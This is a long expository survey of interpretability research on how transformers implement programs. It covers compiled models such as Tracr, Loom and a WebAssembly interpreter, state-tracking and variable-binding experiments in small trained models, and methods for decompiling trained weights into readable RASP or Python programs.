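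One example program from Lindner and colleagues computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation first marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. Each position then averages the values up to and including its own, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve encode the input, one holds the 1 or 0, and one holds the answer.

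A second program sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For the list 30, 10, 20, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0, so a second attention layer moves each number to its place. The RASP program makes all its comparisons at once, without the loop a programmer might use to swap neighbouring items until the list is in order.

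To compile a program, Tracr first builds a graph of which operations depend on which. It works out all the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. It then translates each operation into an MLP or attention block. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every result is ready before another block uses it, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, it assembles the blocks into weight matrices.

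Models made this way compute intermediate results in an order fixed by their layers. Every operation runs on every input, and a program with a longer chain of dependent steps needs more layers. No internal variable selects the next operation. Peter Shaw, James Cohan and colleagues added loops in *ALTA* (2025), a language with its own compiler. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) says that *ALTA* programs compile to Universal Transformers, a type of looped transformer, so a program can repeat a step without new weights for each repetition. *ALTA* was meant to help determine, when a transformer fails at a task, whether the architecture cannot do it or training did not find the solution. If a program for the task compiles and works, the architecture can do it.

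### Where the 2026 designs keep the program, the state and the loop

Turkcan's Loom extends the SUBLEQ machine to 22 instructions and reduces it to eight layers. It can therefore run programs compiled from a subset of C, including a 284-instruction Sudoku solver and a playable version of Snake that takes about 84 passes per game step. It also sorts eight numbers with a conventional loop of comparisons and swaps, each taking several passes. Halting sets the program counter to 0, and the software around the model stops repeating the pass when it detects this value.

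Loom saves layers by turning every instruction into a subtraction. It adds 1 by subtracting −1 and copies a number by subtracting 0 from it. One layer reads the instruction and prepares two numbers, and a later layer always subtracts one from the other. Because the instruction changes only the inputs to this subtraction, the layer that does the arithmetic has no separate components for adding and copying. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from any single layer whether the model is selecting data or selecting an instruction, although the program counter makes the difference clear.

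Loom also has an instruction that writes to an address held in memory, so a program can calculate the address, for example to change item i in a list. Without this instruction, the compiler has to generate a separate branch for every position in the list, and the Sudoku solver grows to 1,085 instructions. A related instruction searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value occurs twice, attention blends the two addresses into a meaningless result, which would not happen in a conventional memory chip.

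*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a design closer to a language model. Tzamos and others at the AI company Percepta built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C programs can compile to, into a transformer with seven layers and 36 numbers per token. The prompt contains the program, and the model runs it by generating tokens that record each step, using at most five per instruction. To add 3 and 5, the program puts 3 and then 5 on a stack, adds them and outputs the result. The generated trace contains 3, then 5, then 8, then the output and a halt.

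The trace only grows, so the model cannot overwrite anything. To read memory, a head has to find the entry for the right address among all the earlier tokens. Keys with two numbers are enough. If an entry for address j has the key (2j, −j²) and the query for address i is (i, 1), their dot product is 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)², which is highest when j = i. Keys this small also allow a faster search than ordinary attention, which compares the query with every earlier key and so takes longer with each token. The best match among points in a plane always lies on the outer boundary of the set, and software can find it in time that grows only with the logarithm of the trace length. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and a solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

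The model in this design recomputes the program counter at every step by summing all its earlier movements, rather than updating a stored number. Each step records how far the counter should move. A head that attends equally to all earlier steps obtains the average movement, and multiplying that by the number of steps gives the current position. For example, if the movements so far are +1, +1, +1 and −2, the average is 0.25 and the counter is at 1.

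Li and colleagues build the program into the weights instead, though their model also records its memory changes in generated text. The model finds the current value at any address, including the program counter's, by reading the most recent entry for that address. Each program line has its own group of attention heads, and in each pass all the groups fetch their lines' fixed operands in parallel. An MLP compares the program counter with every line number and passes on only the operands of the current line. A second round of reading then fetches the values at any addresses the program had to calculate. A probe would detect the operands of lines that are not running, and only an intervention would show that those operands have no effect.

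The model writes the result of one instruction over many tokens, but it computes the whole result at the marker that ends the previous instruction. At each later token, a head finds this marker and copies the result from it, and the distance from the marker determines which bit to write next. If the model recomputed the result partway through, it would read its own half-written entry and could make an error. It therefore uses an internal program counter to select the line and the visible text to track its position within the line.

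| Design | Program | State | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giannou and colleagues | Instruction columns in the input | Memory and scratchpad columns | Output becomes the next input |
| Lindner and colleagues | Weights | Residual stream | None |
| *ALTA* | Weights | Residual stream | The same layers run repeatedly |
| Turkcan | Instruction columns in the input | Memory and scratchpad columns | Software repeats the pass until the counter is 0 |
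| Tzamos | Prompt | Generated trace | Token generation |
| Li and colleagues | Weights | Log of memory changes in the generated text | Token generation |

### Circuits and processors inside pretrained models

These transformers do nothing except run programs, but in November 2026, two papers reported adding exact computation to models that had already learned to use language. One difficulty is that these models normalize their activations, which multiplies every number in the residual stream by a factor that varies from token to token. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) solves this by storing a reference number beside each quantity. Normalization multiplies both by the same factor, so dividing the quantity by the reference number cancels the factor.

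Sah used this method to put circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B without training. On 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers, the two models scored 99.17% and 100%. The program is in the added weights, and the intermediate results are in extra dimensions of the residual stream. The circuits have a fixed number of layers for numbers of a fixed size, with no loop within the calculation. Despite the paper's title, they do not form a CPU in the sense of a machine that fetches and executes instructions. Sah notes that loops of unlimited length would need a recurrent trace.

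Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer, by contrast, does contain a processor. It adds layers to Qwen3.5-4B that implement a 32-bit RISC-V processor, a standard design that runs ordinary compiled programs (Chawla and Dhiman, *LM²*, 2026). A later version, QwenPU, can run a small language model with 260,000 parameters, written as a C program. The processor is in the weights, and each token the larger model generates moves the execution forward. The larger model generates about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story the small model writes.

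Chawla and Dhiman avoided that overhead by removing the instruction cycle. They trained a small story-writing model under constraints that allowed them to compile its calculations directly into 40 added layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The larger model produces one character of the story per token. It performs about 1.26 million of the small model's weight operations per token, compared with roughly six in QwenPU. The story model's weights are its program, recurrent layers store its recent characters, and token generation provides the loop. A counter runs from 0 to 127, but it only selects values from a table that makes the text less repetitive. The calculation is the same at every step. QwenPU is far slower but more flexible, because its processor can run any program that fits in its memory.

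In a machine with an instruction cycle, the result of one step determines which operation comes next. A loop and a state are therefore not enough to make an instruction cycle. The story model has both, as does any language model that generates text.

### What hand-built models can show about trained ones

The SUBLEQ machine has all five features of sequential control. Its scratchpad passes intermediate results from one stage to the next, its addresses are separate from the values they point to, its memory cells keep the latest value, its program counter tracks its place in the program, and its flag selects the next instruction. A transformer can therefore contain all five, as long as something outside the layers repeats the forward pass. Loom and the SUBLEQ machine use a software loop that feeds the entire grid back in, while the designs by Tzamos and by Li and colleagues need only ordinary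 token generation.

Because researchers know how these models work, they can also use them to test interpretability methods, which is the purpose Lindner and colleagues intended for Tracr. A good method should detect how the designs differ. A probe should be able to read the program counter in both the SUBLEQ machine and the Percepta interpreter. If researchers overwrote the counter for one step, the SUBLEQ machine would continue from the new address. The interpreter would execute the wrong instruction once, then recompute its place from the recorded movements at the next step. The change would persist only if the wrong instruction had recorded a different movement. The same experiment on a trained model could show which of the two designs it resembles, if either.

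However, compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained models. In Loom, 99.9% of the weights are zero and the rest take only 27 values. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in overlapping directions, as trained networks often do.

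A blog post from Poggio Lab at MIT goes further and treats the ordinary transformer as a computer. It maps each transformer block onto one cycle of reading and processing, with attention as a "fuzzy GOTO command" and the MLP as the processor. But attention in an ordinary block retrieves data, and the layers always run in the same order, whatever the data contain. To implement a jump, Giannou and colleagues had to add a stored address, a rule for replacing it, and a loop that returns to the same layers.

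None of the constructions is evidence that ordinary training leads to such a design. Giannou and colleagues thought it conceivable that models like GPT-3 use similar subroutines, but warned that their method "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". In Sah's experiments, a short fine-tuning run on 12,800 arithmetic problems brought the same two models to only 42.2% and 61.7% accuracy, although weights that solve nearly all the problems exist. Longer training might have raised these scores.

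However, Turkcan also cites a 2025 proof by Artur Back de Luca and colleagues that two-layer networks can learn to execute binary addition and a subtract-and-branch instruction exactly. A network can therefore learn a processor's individual steps if it is trained on them. But a language model learns from text, which mostly omits these steps, and it can often predict the next word without them.

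## Which procedures small models learn in controlled experiments

Hand-built transformers show which procedures a transformer can implement. To find out which ones training produces, researchers train small models on a single artificial task and study their internals. The correct value of every intermediate result is known, so researchers can predict which values each candidate procedure would leave in the activations.

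### Four procedures for tracking shuffled objects

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used the shuffling task that is complexity theorists' standard example. The model reads a list of shuffles and must output the current arrangement after each one. In the eight-step example below, three objects start in the order ABC, and "rotate" moves the first object to the end.

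| Token | Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap places 1 and 2 | BAC |
| 2 | rotate | ACB |
| 3 | swap places 2 and 3 | ABC |
| 4 | swap places 1 and 2 | BAC |
| 5 | rotate | ACB |
| 6 | swap places 1 and 3 | BCA |
| 7 | swap places 2 and 3 | BAC |
| 8 | rotate | ACB |

Li, Guo and Andreas describe four procedures that a transformer might use. Each is a rule for h(t, l), the content of the residual stream at token t after layer l. Before the first layer, every token holds only its own shuffle, so h(t, 0) = a(t).

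The *sequential* procedure carries out the shuffles one at a time. Token t keeps its own shuffle until the previous token has the arrangement up to that point, and then combines the two:

h(t, t − 1) = h(t − 1, t − 2) followed by a(t)

In the example, layer 1 produces the arrangement after shuffle 2, layer 2 produces the one after shuffle 3, and so on. Combining eight shuffles takes seven compositions, so the final arrangement, ACB, first appears at layer 7.

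The *associative* procedure is the associative scan. Each token combines its own summary with a summary from further back, and the distance doubles with each layer:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l − 1), l − 1) followed by h(t, l − 1)

After layer l, token t holds the combined effect of the latest 2^l shuffles, so three layers are enough for the example.

| Layer | Combined shuffles and their effect |
|---|---|
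| 1 | 1–2: swap places 2 and 3. 3–4: move the last object to the front. 5–6: swap places 2 and 3. 7–8: swap places 1 and 3. |
| 2 | 1–4: swap places 1 and 2. 5–8: rotate. |
| 3 | 1–8: swap places 2 and 3, which turns ABC into ACB. |

Shuffles 5 to 8 amount to the same rotation whatever the arrangement was after shuffle 4, so the model can summarize them without knowing that arrangement. After layers 1 and 2, token 8 holds a combined change rather than the current state.

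The *parallel* procedure uses the same number of layers however long the list is. It works for three objects because every shuffle is either a rotation or a rotation plus one fixed swap. A model can count all the swaps at once, reverse each rotation that has an odd number of swaps before it, add up the rotations and take the remainder after dividing by 3. For five objects, no procedure with a fixed number of layers works for lists of every length if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

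The *parity-associative* procedure begins with one part of this shortcut. An arrangement's parity is even or odd according to the number of swaps it takes to reach it from the start, and a rotation counts as two swaps. The example contains five swaps and three rotations, so the total is odd. This rules out ABC, BCA and CAB and leaves three candidates. An associative scan then finds the right one. Li, Guo and Andreas write the residual stream as two registers, ε for the parity and κ for everything else:

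ε(t, l) = ε(t, l − 1)

κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t − 2^(l − 1), l − 1), κ(t, l − 1))

They leave the function comp unspecified because trained models seem to represent the rest of the information differently across training runs.

### The pattern each procedure should leave

Li, Guo and Andreas used a form of activation patching called *prefix patching* to tell the procedures apart. They ran a model on an original list and an altered list that differed only in the first shuffle. During the altered run, they replaced the activations at tokens 1 to t, at one layer, with those from the original run. If the model then gave the original answer, the effect of the first shuffle had not yet moved beyond token t at that layer.

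In the example, the sequential procedure would carry this effect to token 2 in layer 1, token 3 in layer 2, and so on, reaching token 8 in layer 7. The associative procedure would carry it to token 2 in layer 1, token 4 in layer 2 and token 8 in layer 3. Linear probes for the arrangement and its parity are a separate test.

| Procedure | Tokens to restore after layer l | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
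| Sequential | The first l + 1 | One more arrangement with each layer |
| Parallel | Only the start of the list until the method finishes, then all of it | Every arrangement and parity after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | The first 2^l | About twice as many arrangements with each layer |
| Parity-associative | The first 2^l if the two answers have the same parity. If not, all of them once the model has computed parity. | Every parity after a few layers, and about twice as many arrangements with each layer |

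Li, Guo and Andreas warn that these patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" for concluding that a model uses the corresponding procedure, because a model that works in a more complicated way may show the same pattern.

### What the trained models learned

Li, Guo and Andreas ran most of their experiments on Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. They generated a million different lists of 100 shuffles, with three objects (the group S₃) and with five (S₅). They then fine-tuned the model on 90% of the lists to predict the arrangement of the objects after each shuffle.

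The patching results fell into two clusters, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative pattern. Probing always placed a model in the same cluster as patching did, and attention patterns also supported the split. In the early layers of parity-associative models, some heads attended mainly to the odd shuffles, which a model needs to do to count them. The clearest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the list lengths tested, while no head in the associative models did so at more than about 6%. In the associative models, attention formed a rough tree linking increasingly distant tokens, with extra and crossing branches.

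No model showed signs of step-by-step simulation, but no Pythia or GPT-2 model has enough layers to perform, one per layer, the 99 compositions that a list of 100 shuffles requires. Pythia-160M could have tracked the first 13 arrangements one at a time but would have needed another method for the rest. The absence of the full parallel procedure is more informative, because such a procedure exists for three objects and would fit in a few layers.

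The same model could learn either the associative or the parity-associative procedure depending only on the order of its training data. Architecture and starting weights also mattered, while size had little effect. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two procedures. Pythia models tended towards the associative one if they had first been trained on text, and towards the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer which procedure models learned by first training them on another task. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use it, while models that first learned to predict the next token in documents with recurring topics always learned the associative procedure. Starting with short lists and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect.

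Both types of model worked up to about the length of their training lists and then failed abruptly, although twelve doublings would cover 4,096 shuffles. The associative models usually handled longer lists than the parity-associative models. The latter still got the parity right at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong, which suggests that their scan was the fragile part. They had also learned to compute parity over all 100 shuffles before they could predict the arrangements.

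These experiments gave the models unusual help by supplying the correct arrangement at every token during training. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) recast the task as a record of a Python session that shuffles variables. Transformers learned this version only when the record showed the state frequently. Ordinary code would rarely show it so often.

### Looped models that take one step at a time

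Weight sharing can change which procedure a model learns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers on similar lists of shuffles and found the left-to-right progress missing from the ordinary models. Each loop extended the correct arrangements a fixed number of tokens further along the list.

Each model learned a procedure just fast enough to finish in the number of loops it had during training. Models with as many loops as shuffles completed one shuffle per loop, those with half as many loops completed two, and those with a quarter completed about four. Running more loops than in training often corrected errors late in the list, but too many loops made some models worse.

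Zhang, Hu and colleagues then replaced the activations at one token partway through a run. This disrupted only later tokens whose arrangements the model had not yet worked out. Those arrangements therefore depended on the one at the altered token, as expected if the model updates a state. A stricter test would insert a known arrangement and check that every later one changes accordingly.

The step-by-step method was hard to learn. On A₅, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, only 8 of 22 runs from random weights succeeded. With all 120 rearrangements, models failed under the usual training schedule, but all ten succeeded when they practised combining pairs of rearrangements before longer lists. Both problems are NC¹-complete, so the obstacle was probably the size of the composition table the model had to learn, not the complexity class. Sharing weights across layers also helped. When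 Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared models with equal depth and parameter counts, those with three or more different sets of layer weights failed on A₅ in all nine runs.

### Following chains of variable assignments

In the shuffling task, every line of the input can affect the answer. In a program with many variables, most lines may be irrelevant, and the difficulty is to find the ones that count. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied this problem with programs of 17 lines. Sixteen lines assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and the last asks for the value of one of them. A shortened program might read:

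- b = 8
- k = 3
- q = b
- z = q
- What is z?

To answer 8, the model has to follow z to q and q to b. The programs required one to four of these look-ups, or *hops*. They also contained irrelevant chains, some of which branched off the relevant one. Wu and colleagues often included long irrelevant chains so that a model could not succeed by choosing the value at the end of the longest chain.

A 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters, trained from random weights on 450,000 programs, eventually gave the correct answer for more than 99.9% of new programs. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer was a digit and scored about 12%. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tend to start early in a program. Accuracy began to rise again after about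 14,000 steps, and by step 34,000 the model had learned a general method for following chains. Five more training runs went through the same three phases.

To trace that method, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the relevant chain, then copied activations from the changed program into a run on the original, one token and one layer at a time. In the example, the digit's effect would move from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and then to the question. Most of this movement happened in layers 6 to 9, and heads in layer 11 carried the result to the output. One head in layer 8 took part in two hops, so the model seems to use a similar representation for different links in a chain.

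The model never discarded its early shortcut. When the answer was on line 1, the first layer usually moved the digit straight to the end of the program, and the model used the general method only when the shortcut would fail. The shortcut also made the model less robust to changes in program length. With answers on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, while answers on other lines remained reliable in programs of 2 to 25 lines.

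### Whether the residual stream works as addressable memory

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses its residual stream as addressable memory. They found ten directions that predicted the digit on a line and 26 others that predicted the name of the variable assigned there. When they exchanged only the digit directions between two programs, the answer changed as they had predicted in 92.17% of cases, compared with 87.08% when they exchanged only the name directions. Names and values therefore have separate effects, even though the same vector holds both. This counts against Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to implicit parts.

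*Assign and Add* (2026) describes the matching step more precisely in a small model that looks up two variables and adds their values. The model's first layer puts a transformed copy of each variable's name on the token that holds its value, and a matching copy on the equals sign, where the model uses the value. In the second layer, the attention score between the copies is highest when the names are the same, so the head retrieves the right numbers, and the MLP adds them.

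In both models, a name works as an address. But the model studied by Wu and colleagues seems to copy the value from line to line rather than keep a pointer to the original digit and read it at the end. By the time the question arrives, the vector for "z = q" already contains the 8. There is good evidence that the models look up values by name, but weaker evidence that they keep a lasting pointer.

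Wu and colleagues also tried to read every variable's value from a single vector after each line. The best probe recovered the complete set only 8.90% of the time, and they suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. However, the question comes last and information flows only forwards, so when the model processes "z = q" it has no information about whether the answer will depend on z. It probably resolves irrelevant chains too and stores each value at its own line, so a probe of one vector would miss most of them.

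The model was trained on chains of at most four hops but remained accurate on chains of up to 13, provided the answer was not near the top of the program. At one hop per layer, it could not complete 13 hops in its 12 layers, let alone in the four where most of the movement occurs, so on long chains it must complete several hops in one layer or use a different method. Even with four hops, patching could not trace the digit past the second line of the chain, so the account of the mechanism is incomplete.

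### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, published a year earlier, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a clearer match between layers and steps. They trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal leaf. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root. The model found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

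The model works backwards from the goal, a method called *backward chaining* in classical AI. Suppose the path is 7 → 3 → 9 → 4, with 7 as the root and 4 as the goal. Layer 1 copies the parent in each edge onto the token for the child, and it copies the goal to the last position. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends in 4 and retrieves its parent, 9. Layer 3 retrieves 3, and layer 4 retrieves the root. The model can then output 3 as the next node on the path.

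Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is correct. They swapped a head's output between trees that had the same node at the level the head should have reached but differed elsewhere. Performance hardly changed on paths of up to five edges, the longest that the five layers after the first can climb at one edge per layer.

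For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at tokens whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the main path in the later layers. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these tokens, paths of up to four edges were unaffected, paths of five edges changed slightly and longer ones changed substantially. If neither method reaches the current node, the model uses a heuristic that favours children that are not leaves. The analysis covers only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root. The prompts also used different tokens for a node as parent and as child, which may have made the matching easier.

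In a larger study, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024), models trained on graphs in which a node can have several parents learned to search mainly by merging partial paths. Each node's token held the set of nodes reachable from it. A token could merge its set with that of one of the farthest nodes in it, so the range of the search could double with each layer. The models did not always make the largest possible merge. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models did no better.

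Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that, with suitable weights, the number of steps a transformer can search ahead grows exponentially with its number of layers. A model built this way with k layers, where k is at least 3, can search 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps ahead, or 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. They also proved that training on carefully chosen data can teach a two-layer model depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another.

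*Spectral Journey* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict shortest paths learned to compare distances between vectors that represent the edges, instead of searching from node to node across its layers.

### Chains that a model can follow faster

The tree experiments show that models can also combine look-ups in parallel. Each line of a program could find the line it refers to and copy that line's reference, so that it points two steps back along the chain. Repeating this would take it four steps back, then eight. This method is called *pointer doubling*. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that efficient transformers need about log k layers to follow k references, and that this many is enough. Models they trained on the task needed a similar number of layers and resembled the theoretical construction.

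Other models fall between single hops and doubling. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) studied how pretrained models follow chains of assignments. The models reliably followed fewer than four lines until a small added component extended their reach. With the component added, information moved down the chain from line to line in a relay, and attention reached two, three, four, six and seven lines back in successive layers. Small looped models trained from random weights showed a similar link between how far attention reached and how far the relay advanced.

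Looped models can also do look-ups one at a time. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave models the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and asked which node lies a certain number of hops from the start. A model that repeated a four-layer block eight times advanced about one hop per loop, while a model that repeated an eight-layer block four times advanced several hops per loop. An ordinary 32-layer model could also learn the task with a lower learning rate, but probes found almost none of the intermediate nodes in its first 25 layers, and then all of them within the next few.

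To check whether the looped model used these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues copied its activations from one run into another run on the same cycle with a different starting point. After enough loops, the model always completed the copied walk and gave that walk's answer. If the activations contained only a current position, the model should also have been able to continue from there on a different cycle, but this worked in only one of five training runs. The activations probably contain more than a position, or store the position in a form that depends on the original cycle.

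A looped model can also advance at different rates on different inputs. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), a model that repeated a two-layer block advanced about one node per loop on some walks and two on others, using the same weights.

### Why shuffles and look-ups favour different procedures

Neighbouring shuffles are easy to combine early because their positions show which ones are adjacent, and the result is always another single shuffle, so the summary doesn't grow. A line such as "q = b" doesn't show where the program sets b. The model has to match the names before it can use that line, and each match may reveal which name to look for next.

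The number of steps matters as well. The table compares the steps that each task requires with the layers or loops available.

| Task and model | Steps required | Layers or loops | Procedure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles, ordinary model | Up to 99 | 12 layers | Associative scan, sometimes with parity first |
| Shuffles, looped model | One per shuffle | As many loops as shuffles | One shuffle per loop |
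| Variables, ordinary model | Up to 4 | 12 layers | Look-ups along the chain, with a shortcut for line 1 |
| Trees, ordinary model | Sometimes more than 5 | 6 layers | One level per layer, then merging |
| Cycle, looped model | Up to 8 | 8 loops | About one hop per loop |

These results suggest that models often learn a step-by-step method where it fits in their layers and combine steps where it doesn't. Twelve layers are enough for four look-ups one after another, and doubling would save only two rounds. Ninety-nine compositions are too many to do one after another, so an ordinary model has to combine them. The tree model used both approaches, depending on whether the path was too long to climb directly. Looped models took larger steps when they had fewer loops. The ordinary 32-layer model of Sesodia and colleagues is an exception. It had enough layers to spread eight hops across its depth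 but did not do so, which suggests that shared weights may be as important as available depth.

All of these tasks repeat one kind of operation on new data. A model can solve them without a place marker that selects between different operations, so they are poor tests for a program counter. The looped model of Sesodia and colleagues receives a signal that identifies the current loop, but the researchers built that signal in. The tree model comes closest to making a conditional choice, because the head in its sixth layer does not climb any further when the root is only four edges above the goal. To show that this is a learned stopping rule, researchers would have to find the signal that the root has been reached, change it, and see whether the head resumes climbing.

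## Converting trained weights back into readable programs

The experiments on shuffles and look-ups compared small models with procedures that researchers had thought of in advance. A decompiler would turn the weights into readable source code, so researchers would not need to propose candidate procedures first. This is the reverse of what Tracr does, and is harder because ordinary training mixes variables together and the resulting weights may not correspond to any program short enough to understand.

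### Restricting the model so that it converts to code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided this difficulty by limiting what a model could learn. In their design, every variable has its own place in the residual stream. An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Each possible query value matches exactly one key value, and the head copies from the nearest match instead of blending several. An MLP reads two variables and works as a look-up table. Any model that obeys these rules converts exactly into Python, mostly as long series of if-statements.

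Gradient descent makes small changes to numbers, but these rules require choosing between distinct options. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each option, gradually pushed the probabilities toward 0 or 1, and kept the most likely options at the end.

One model learned to complete sequences such as a1b2b2a, where the answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier a. Its first attention head copies each token to the next position. Its second head finds a position where the copied token matches the current letter and retrieves the number there. Researchers had already found this two-step mechanism, called an *induction head*, in ordinary language models.

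On seven algorithmic tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, five of the programs were more than 99% accurate. The restrictions had several costs, however:

- **Accuracy.** With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the restricted models fell further behind standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case.
- **Readability.** The best sorting program had 1,503 lines, or 635 after automatic clean-up. In a shorter one, a head checks whether the list contains a 1 when filling the early places and a 4 when filling later ones. This is a rule of thumb for lists of up to eight tokens, not a sorting method.
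- **Training.** A simple program can reverse a string of any length, but training on strings of up to 16 tokens reached only about 24% accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention heads and the MLP's choice of inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they also left the second head's matching rule to training, no run exceeded 41%.

The restriction's effect on performance varied by task. The restricted model outperformed a standard transformer at labelling names in news articles, with an F1 score of 76.1 against 70.5. F1 accounts for both missed names and false alarms.

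Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, used a similar design in which the residual stream is a list of separate numbers. They checked whether each head always reads from a fixed distance back or always reads the largest or smallest recent value, then used a search program to find a short formula for each small MLP. The extracted Python was fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, such as adding the last two inputs. On one, a simulation of magnetic motion, it was only 2% accurate.

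### Translating an ordinary transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from conventionally trained transformers with standard attention and MLPs. Its method first rewrites the whole model as a program, then removes as much of the program as possible.

The target language, D-RASP, keeps RASP's basic operations but uses softmax attention, so it can reproduce a real attention head. It begins with two variables: t(i), which marks the token at position i, and p(i), which marks the position itself. The residual stream before the first layer is E t(i) + P p(i), where E and P are the model's embedding matrices. Substituting this into a head's attention score splits the score into four parts:

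[Q x(i)] · [K x(j)] = t(i)ᵀA₁t(j) + t(i)ᵀA₂p(j) + p(i)ᵀA₃t(j) + p(i)ᵀA₄p(j)

A₁ is EᵀQᵀKE, and the other three matrices have the same form. The multiplication removes the model's hidden dimensions, so each entry of A₁ is the score for one particular token attending to another, and a person can read A₁ as a table.

Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for every route information could have taken through the earlier heads and MLPs. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program computes exactly what the transformer computes, provided the model works equally well when normalization uses a fixed factor for every token.

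The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer model translates into 56 lines and a four-layer model into 16,201,616. To avoid writing them all out, the method prunes in stages, first removing whole connections between components, then individual routes and attention terms. Each connection has a gate that can replace its signal with a constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "keep only the largest entry".

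On the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, both models were reduced to the same three-line program that calculates each letter's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and outputs the letter with the highest score.

### A sorting program, line by line

A one-layer, one-head model learned to continue a list such as 10, 15, 4, 9 with the same numbers in order, followed by an end marker. The method reduced it to five lines, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

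1. s1 = select(query = token, key = token, table A)
2. a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3. new_a1 = elementwise(a1)
4. scores = project(new_a1, identity)
5. prediction = softmax(scores)

Line 1 compares the current token with every earlier one. Table A gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current number, and lower scores as the gap widens. When the current token is the separator after the list, it scores the smallest number highest. Line 2 turns the scores into attention weights and records how much weight each number received. Line 3 keeps the number with the most weight, or selects the end marker if no number clearly stands out. Line 4 uses the result unchanged as scores for the next token, and line 5 turns those scores into probabilities.

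| Latest token | Where most of the weight goes | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | Spread out, since nothing is larger | End marker |

The five lines are less simple than they look. Table A has more than 20,000 entries, one for every pair of numbers up to about 150. Line 3 is still a small neural network because nothing in the library matched it. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from sample inputs. The program's complete output matches the model's on 90% of lists, the minimum they accept. Across all their published programs, library operations replaced about a third of the attention and output tables and a fifth of the MLPs.

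### Short programs and longer inputs

In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. The five lines above don't refer to the list's length, so a model that has learned them can apply them to 100 numbers as well as to 10. A model with separate rules for early and late places has no rule for place 100. The conjecture is about which programs exist, and Huang and colleagues tested whether trained models contain them.

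The researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on up to 150, and kept the model that generalized best on each task. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. For the languages, the model had to predict which symbols could come next. Where the model generalized, decompilation succeeded on all 8 algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 languages. It failed on all 6 tasks where no model generalized.

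For the models that did not generalize, the method usually returned either a large tangle of connections or a smaller program that disagreed with the model. This may be partly because a program has to match the model's errors on long inputs, and those errors may follow no pattern. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but failed on the longest inputs. When the program had to match the model only at the training lengths, three of the models became decompilable. The other three did not, although their answers at those lengths were almost all correct.

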